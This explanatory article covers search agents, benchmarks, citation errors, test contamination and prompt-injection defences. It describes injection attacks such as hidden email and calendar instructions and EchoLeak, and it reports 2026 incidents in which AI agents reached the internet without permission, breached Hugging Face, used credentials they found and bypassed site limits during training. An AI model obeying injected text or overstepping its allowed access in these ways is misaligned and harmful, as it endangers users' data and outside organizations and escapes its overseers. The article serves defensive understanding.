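OpenAI built an early version of this loop in 2021. WebGPT, described by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, was a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only browser. It wrote commands to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, then answered from the quotations. OpenAI first trained it to imitate people doing the same task, then trained a second model on people's choices between pairs of answers and used that model to pick the best of many WebGPT answers. Human judges preferred the answers picked this way to those written by the people WebGPT had learned to imitate 56% of the time.

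Connected chatbots reached the public in early 2023, when Microsoft added one to its search engine Bing and OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. A plugin let the model call an outside service, such as a travel site, by following a written description of the calls the service accepted. OpenAI later dropped plugins, but developers still needed a common way to describe tools. If 10 AI applications each need a custom connection to 50 services, developers must build 500 connectors. With a shared standard, they build one for each application and one for each service, or 60 in all. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and other companies adopted it.

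Many websites offer no interface for software, so in 2025 several companies released agents that use pages made for people. OpenAI released Operator in January and Atlas in October. The agent's software sends the model an image of the page, the model replies with a click or keystrokes, and the software returns an image of the result. This works on almost any site, but it makes reading harder to separate from acting, because the same kind of click can open an article or place an order.

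By late 2026, search had become an ordinary tool that a model chooses when to use. In July, OpenAI shut down two older models built for search. It now recommends GPT-6 Astra for questions that need several sources, because the model can refine its searches as it reads. It also suggests running long research jobs in the background, since they can take several minutes.

### Teaching a model to search

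Recording people's searches, as the WebGPT team did, is slow, and a model trained only on recordings learns to imitate their habits. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts each question several times, searching as it likes, and a grader gives each attempt a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one common method, the software turns the reward into an advantage A by comparing it with the other attempts at the same question:

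A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. In simplified form, the training procedure then adjusts the weights to increase

A × Σ mₜ log p(yₜ)

for each attempt, where yₜ is token t, and mₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a web page. Setting mₜ to 0 keeps the procedure from training the model to write the pages it has read. Queries and reading steps from successful attempts become more likely. Nobody marks which query helped, so a useless query in a successful attempt gets the same credit, and only a large number of attempts evens this out.

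Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of masking in *Search-R1* and trained their models on a stored copy of Wikipedia. With stored pages, the same query always returns the same results, but a model trained this way may be unprepared for dead links, cookie notices and pages that change. *ZeroSearch* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model in place of a search engine and stored pages. This model wrote both useful and useless results, with more useless ones as training went on. Invented results can teach a model to search again when the first page is poor, but they are not a source of facts.

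Rewarding a model for its final answer also encourages any shortcut that leads to it. The Tribune reports that Claude models used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their internet tools, and that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward such workarounds. Developers therefore have to check how a model reached its answers as well as how many it got right.

Training a search agent can also improve its answers when it isn't searching. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an open search agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. With search switched off, it beat the model its developers started from on all six sets. On one of the hardest, it scored 28.5% and the original model scored 21.8%.

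### How well connected models find answers

BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in April 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. People who tried them gave up on about 70% after two hours of searching. At launch, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting 84% for Claude Opus 4.6.

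A high score on such a test may partly reflect recall, because a model can guess the answer from its weights and use the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer browsing test, raises this doubt in its subtitle. Questions on such tests are also unusual, since most people ask about topics that many pages cover, often badly, and the difficulty is choosing between those pages and reporting them correctly.

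*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the larger studies of that skill, tested four assistants on news. The European Broadcasting Union ran it with the BBC and other public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions to the assistants' free versions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%.

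| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant problem and about 18% had a significant sourcing problem. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

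In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. All these assistants have changed since, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to look for than of how often they happen in late 2026.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

In one answer from the EBU study, Gemini attributed claims about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of them. Anyone who clicked the link would have found that the video didn't support the claims, but not that the Radio France item was satire.

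Citations that don't support the text are an old problem. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked four early AI search products. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The EBU's sourcing category also includes answers with no sources, so its 31% can't be compared with these figures to measure progress.

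A cited page can also support a false claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. The model correctly found no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A check that only compares an answer with its cited pages would have passed this answer.

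The charity Full Fact asked chatbots about claims just before publishing its articles on them, then asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some models gave the right answer once the article was online, often citing it, which shows how quickly search can pass on a correction. Others repeated the error. Full Fact picked claims that were already spreading and hard to judge, so the 39 errors don't show how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong.

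### Newer tests of chatbots

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a more systematic test from 2026, in which the charity asked chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country.

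*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. This is the Ostley problem with one of the best-known offices in the world, so the right answer was certainly online. The model may not have searched, or may have relied on an old page.

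Good sources don't guarantee a correct answer either. Gemini was asked how many migrants had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

Chatbots did better against foreign propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them corrected the false premise.

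NPR also counted how often each tool left a false story entirely unchallenged. Chatbots did so less often than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Comparing chatbots with search engines is fairer than comparing them with a perfect answer, because most people who don't ask a chatbot will use a search engine. But the test covered only known propaganda that fact-checkers had already written about, so the chatbots had fact-checks to find.

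### When the test's answers are online

Live search can spoil a test, because many test questions are on the web along with their answers. An agent that finds such a page can copy the answer instead of working it out. Removing the questions from the training corpus doesn't prevent this, since the agent finds them during the test.

Wang and colleagues looked for three kinds of leak in the search records of Tongyi DeepResearch. In the mildest, the search results included addresses of sites that host tests or exam questions, which the team detected by matching address patterns. In the second, a page contained the question or its source but not the answer. The team detected these leaks by finding the longest stretch of text the page shared with the question. In the third, the page also contained the answer, and the team used a language model as a judge to detect this. On one set of questions,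 the judge detected 83% of the leaked answers that human checkers had identified, with no false alarms.

On MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, 8% of the agent's provisional answers were right just before it found a page with the answer, and 90% were right one step later. Seeing the question without the answer had no consistent effect. According to the paper, agents scored over 95% after finding an answer, however hard the test, but its own figure for MedXpertQA, a harder set, is 74%.

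The effect on overall scores is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues put it at up to 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. That matches the difference between the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, and its score on those where no suspicious address appeared, 20.8%. But the agent found leaked answers for only three of the 149, and those could have added at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the difference may be because the questions with suspicious addresses were easier.

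Leaks were much more common on MedMCQA, a set of Indian exam questions that has been online for years. The agent found the answers to 24% of the questions online and got about 95% of those questions right. Search raised its score on the whole set from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the leaked questions were as hard as the others, they account for about 5 points of the 15-point gain, and searches that found useful information but not the leaked answers could explain the rest.

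A high leak rate doesn't always inflate a score. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. They would matter more on a test the model couldn't already pass from memory.

Testers can block known sites, but copies turn up on forums and revision pages. Restricting the agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leaks either. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search selected collections such as the medical archive PubMed, showed no leaks on MedQA but had a leak rate of 78% on a test written from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of pages and keeping test questions private. A closed collection also makes scores easier to compare, because no agent benefits from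 a better search engine, but it can't show how well an agent handles the live web. To test that, testers need new questions about recent events, which they have to replace as the answers spread online.

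## Protecting a connected model from hostile instructions in what it reads

A connected model reads text written by strangers, and some of that text contains instructions meant for the model. An email might include white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to forward the user's bank statements. If the assistant obeys, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, which researchers call indirect when the instruction comes from a page, file or message rather than from the user. An injected instruction works immediately and without changing the model's weights, whereas text planted in training data must first affect what the model learns.

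Greshake and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one of their tests, an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article made a search application built with GPT-4 look up a second instruction elsewhere. In another, the hostile text was inside a picture.

### One stream of tokens

A connected model is vulnerable to hostile instructions because of how it receives text. Software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched pages into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts each next token from the whole sequence. Nothing in that calculation separates instructions from information. Developers put markers around each part, and training makes the model more likely to obey the parts marked as coming from the developer or the user. But this is a learned tendency, and unusual text can overcome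 it.

The model can't ignore every instruction it finds on a page. If a user wants a parking permit and the Ostley council's website says "Send two proofs of address", a useful assistant acts on that line. The model has to infer the user's purpose, because only that purpose distinguishes this instruction from a hostile one.

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Suppose the council's website has a search box for names and pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types command language instead of a name can make the database reveal or delete its records. This is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to look up.

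David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar cure. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so developers have no separate channel for data. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix this weakness in a language model, and he advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

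He also points to the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few had protection. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins, and he fears that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A model that follows a hostile instruction can do little harm if it has no private data to steal and no way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An email assistant that can read a mailbox and send replies has all three, as does a browser agent logged in to a bank.

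*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a flaw found by the company Miggo Security let strangers use ordinary calendar features to obtain private data. A stranger could send someone a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When that person later asked Gemini an innocent question about the day's meetings, Gemini gave a harmless answer but also wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event. In many companies, the stranger could read that event. Few people would have thought of creating a calendar event as a way for data to leave a company. The flaw has since been repaired.

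EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, required no mistake by the user. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, an outsider with no access to a company's Copilot could obtain data by emailing an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, the reply could carry the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. The attack got past Copilot's classifier for detecting injections, its filter for outside links, and browser rules about which sites could supply content.

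Such attacks have become more common since. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Anthropic's Chrome extension, and another corrupted an agent's stored memory, which can carry a hostile instruction into later sessions. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for indirect injection. Established companies have also put instructions where other people's agents would read them. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud has promised to stop sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had used the prompts to counter abuse of its services.

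### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes in the UK and the US and several AI developers. In simulated tasks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and kept it out of its final reply to the user.

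Some attacks succeeded against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and could have been due to chance. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but add that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside items a day.

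Low rates add up because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated tries at extracting a memorized passage. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, that gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or a 63% chance that at least one attempt works.

Independence often fails, however. Suppose an attack always works on one task in a hundred and never on the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but against a task picked at random, 100 attempts do no better than one. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan beat that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts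 would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. (The single-attempt figure is far above the competition's 0.5%, probably because this test used attacks chosen for their strength, while the competition counted every exploratory try.)

Attempts may also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People learn from their failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a text that works on one user's agent will often work on another's. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although the Claude models had resisted about 99% of all attempts. An attacker who finds one working text can put it on a popular page and wait for agents to read it. But repeated failures may alert the defender, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they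 can reveal an attacker who is still practising.

Attacks also carry over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model that anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5, so practising on a free model seems to be poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

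### The system cards of late 2026

Developers publish success rates in system cards, their safety reports on new models. The table gives results from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, for models using extended reasoning, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026. The last column shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Who ran it | Model | Attempts allowed | At least one success |
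|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 15 | 2.0% |
| 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 15 | 20.0% |
| 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |
| 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Anthropic, with a Gray Swan tool | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 200 per scenario | 13 scenarios |
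| Coding, 40 scenarios | Anthropic, with a Gray Swan tool | Claude Opus 5, with detectors | 200 per scenario | 4 scenarios |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 10 per scenario | 11 scenarios |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, with its strongest safeguards | 10 per scenario | None |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other. Both companies have since released newer models, and these figures may not apply to them.

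A model's resistance to hostile instructions can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the figure to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. By July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 computer scenarios after 200 attempts each. About 7.5% of attempts worked in that scenario, but the average across all 14 was 0.54%. A company whose own use resembles the weak scenario would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

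Newer and larger models don't always resist attacks better. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and in 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Anyone choosing a model for an agent should look up its attack success rate for the agent's task and how many attempts that rate is based on.

### Training the model to resist

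The most direct defence is to train the model on many injections and reward it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI automated this with GPT-Red, an attacking model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play and rewarded it for finding successful injections. As GPT-Red improves, the model being defended is trained on harder examples.

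Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate in OpenAI's indirect tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But GPT-Red helped produce both the training and the test, so other attackers might do better. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, so they must have worked on average at least 0.6% of the time per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's test.

Training adds no delay when the model is in use and doesn't limit its tools. But a model trained to distrust instructions in documents may also ignore legitimate ones, such as the council's request for proofs of address. OpenAI says its method preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but gives no figure for this alongside the attack rates.

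Developers can reinforce the training by marking which text is untrusted. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and David C accepts that such marking makes injection harder. But the model still reads the marks and the hostile text in one stream, so the marks can't force it to ignore hostile instructions.

### Detecting hostile text

A detector is a separate classifier that checks each page or tool result before the model acts on it. A trained detector can recognize more rewordings of a hostile instruction than a list of forbidden phrases, which is of little use because attackers can avoid the listed wording. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, cut the success rate of coding attacks from 0.56% to 0.18% per attempt for Opus 5, and from 7.03% to 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. Both rates fell by about two-thirds, but Opus 4.8 with probes was still more vulnerable to these attacks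 than Opus 5 without them.

How much a detector reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how often it flags harmless pages. Anthropic's injection test results don't include this rate. Suppose one page in 100,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile pages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will interrupt the agent for more than 1,000 harmless pages for each attack it catches. A developer who finds this intolerable will make the detector less sensitive, and more attacks will get through.

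Anthropic's auto mode adds a second classifier, which examines the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. This helps even if the hostile text goes unrecognized, because an unexpected bank transfer looks suspicious whatever caused it. With both layers on, the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic describes the layers as failing independently, but an attacker could look for actions that resemble the user's task closely enough to pass the second check. The competition used such actions, including marking an important email as read.

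### Asking the user first

Software can also stop before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. OpenAI tested a related measure, a policy in the model's instructions that tells it when to ask. In simulated office tasks, the policy reduced the share of runs with unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unauthorized transactions fell most, from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, the overall share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks didn't improve.

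These tests covered unintended outcomes in general, so they don't measure protection against injection. A hostile instruction might also cause the model to skip the question. A confirmation step that the surrounding software enforces is stronger, because the model can't skip it. It should show the exact recipient and contents of a message, since a hijacked model could misdescribe the message.

Approval requests take up the user's time and attention, so an agent that needs approval for everything saves little work. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests in a morning is also unlikely to read the next one closely. Anthropic is relying on its classifiers instead. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that auto mode has become the default in the coding tool Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, software decides on many actions that the user would otherwise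 have to approve.

### Removing one of the three conditions

A developer can prevent data theft without detecting hostile instructions by making sure that Willison's three conditions never occur together. Removing any one of them is enough, but each removal gives up a different use of the model.

Removing private data leaves a research agent that can read the whole web but not the user's files, which is a small loss if the task needs only public information. Removing untrusted content suits an assistant that answers from a company handbook, provided outsiders can't write any of what it reads. That is hard to ensure, because job applications, customer emails and calendar invitations all bring outside text into internal systems. Removing the way out lets the agent read everything but send nothing, so it can't reply to messages or fill in forms online. The developer also has to find every route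 by which data can leave, including page requests that carry data in the address and shared calendars like the one in the Gemini case.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the Ostley council wouldn't be allowed to search its staff records, so an assistant reading the email shouldn't be able to search them either, at least until it has finished with the email and cleared it from its context.

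An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, so this defence is more dependable than one judged by its success rate in tests. But it protects only against data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still follow a hostile instruction to delete files, if it has permission to, or to give the user a false answer.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep all three conditions while controlling how they combine. Its main idea is that the model deciding what to do should never see the untrusted text.

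Suppose a user writes, "Email the agenda of the next Ostley council meeting to Ruth." The system then works in four steps:

1. A planning model, which sees only this request, writes a short program: fetch the council's page, extract the agenda, look up Ruth's address and send the email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the page.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the agenda as a piece of data.
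4. Before sending, the software checks where each value came from. The address came from the user's contacts, so the rules allow the email. If it had come from a web page, the rules could require approval or block the message.

A hostile instruction on the council's page can fool only the second model, which can't send anything. At worst, that model returns something false in place of the agenda, so Ruth may get the wrong meeting time, but the attacker doesn't get the user's contacts. This protection comes from the program and the rules, so it also holds against new attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the design in companies, contrasts it with an ordinary sandbox. If the sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still cause data to be sent in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each message came from.

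The design limits flexibility. "Do whatever the council's letter asks" is a reasonable request, but the planner can't write the program without knowing what the letter says. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones block useful work or require approval too often, while loose ones let data through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies a technical weakness: the plans are written in a restricted form of the Python programming language, and some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper proposes a simpler, purpose-built language. Microsoft has developed a related approach called FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

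### Whether better models can solve the problem

Opus 5's results have encouraged the view that prompt injection can be solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a browser test in which no attack succeeded. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had said that the problem may never be fully solved, and experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) called the risk "a feature not a bug". A model is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, and attackers can give it instructions in the same way.

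The zero is weaker evidence for the optimistic view than the headline suggests. Attacks still succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 on its own. They failed completely only with auto mode, so the result speaks for the model and the software around it together. And with 129 scenarios, a true failure rate of 2.3% per scenario would still produce no failures about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05

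Anthropic itself had earlier described a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem, PYMNTS reports.

Attackers who adapt to a specific defence have beaten many published defences, including some with reported attack success rates of zero. David C asks for safeguards that don't depend on a language model, because models have no firm boundary between data and instructions. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what an agent does. They cite attacks that worked on more than one model, including one template that worked, almost unchanged, on 21 of their 41 tasks and on nine models. Parameterised queries protect a database from injection whatever the input, but testing a model can't give the same assurance because it covers only the attacks that someone tried.

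Supporters of training can fairly answer that few security measures come with a proof, and that the rates have fallen fast. Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of browser attempts in May, and Opus 5 in 3.70% in July. For an agent that compares holiday prices without access to payments, a small remaining risk may be acceptable, and the limits of a design like CaMeL may not be worth it. The argument is much weaker for an agent that reads a company's incoming mail and can also search its records. Anyone can write to it, as often as they like, and one successful attack could expose everything it can access. Its developer should assume that some hostile text will eventually take control of the model, and design the system to limit what the model can then reach. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that it may not be a good use for a language model.

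## Limiting what the model itself does online

A connected model can do harm online without reading any hostile text. It may use a password it finds, or submit a form without being asked, because that seems to help with its task. In 2026, models from several developers did things like this to real organizations, mostly during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by cutting off models' access to the live web in parts of their training and testing, but the models they sell kept their access.

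### The older case for an offline system

The idea of keeping a powerful AI system offline is older than today's language models. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", a system that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. If the isolation holds, such a system can't break into other computers or copy itself to them.

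Roman Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, treated isolation as a computer security problem in which the goal is to keep a system from exchanging information with the outside through unauthorized channels. He also suggested narrowing the authorized channel, for example by asking the system only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time.

One reply is that isolation makes a system less useful. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because nobody outside could learn anything from it. Under Yampolskiy's rule, a system could save people years of work but couldn't tell them anything they couldn't have worked out themselves. An offline system also goes out of date, like the model that still names Martin Cole as mayor.

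Critics also reply that a system can influence the world through its answers. If the Ostley council asks an offline system where to build a school and follows the advice, the system has in effect chosen the site. A system much cleverer than its users might also persuade them to connect it to the internet. Armstrong and colleagues discussed resetting the system between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a plan over many conversations, but concluded that even an oracle could still be dangerous.

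Isolating a model therefore does little to protect against a false or persuasive answer, because the person who reads it can still act on it or repeat it. Isolation protects outsiders much better when the danger is that the model might reach their computers, and these outsiders suffered most of the harm in 2026.

### What models did online in 2026

OpenAI's agents caused the most serious case. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to May, when the company was training several research models it didn't intend to release. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such access at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the agents had also set up a shared message board. They repaired the faults they knew about, and testing resumed.

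Starting on 11 July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company that created FineWeb and hosts other developers' models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. On 9 July, an agent had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

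Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company established that its own agents were involved. It notified Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) describes two more cases, both from outside testers. In one, the security company Irregular had told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The made-up target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on 29 July. It had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account on 4 August.

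On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised three organizations during security exercises. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, agents went beyond the simulated networks 19 times. Two of these events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Sol used an access token that another agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services, and put attack software on a publicly accessible server. The attack failed, and there is no evidence that any outside machine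 contacted the server. The institute detected the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), its search tool returned nothing useful, so the model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and question a public chatbot. This did far less harm than the July attack, but it happened after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its isolation. The company published a report on 25 September.

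Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude models had worked around site restrictions and submitted real forms. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that this happened in internal use as well as in tests.

OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized and admitted its response had been inadequate. The Geek is a weak source for this, since it also claims that nobody could establish how the September model got out, although OpenAI has named the configuration error responsible.

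OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Only a few of those cases have a published account.

### The causes developers give

The models got online in different ways. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws in a supporting service. Configuration errors left internet access open in Irregular's exercise and in the run of 20 September, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with a testing partner. At the UK institute, the connection was intentional, but nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could use it for. The institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

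Testers had also removed safeguards. They often do this because a test of what a model can do is less informative if a filter blocks its attempts. OpenAI's July evaluation ran without the operating instructions, automatic reviewers and monitoring that its products have. The company later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during this evaluation, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

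OpenAI also replayed the July records through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident in the future.

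Problems caused by training are harder to fix than a software flaw or a wrong setting, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting around an obstacle. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the July model. The training reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the attack.

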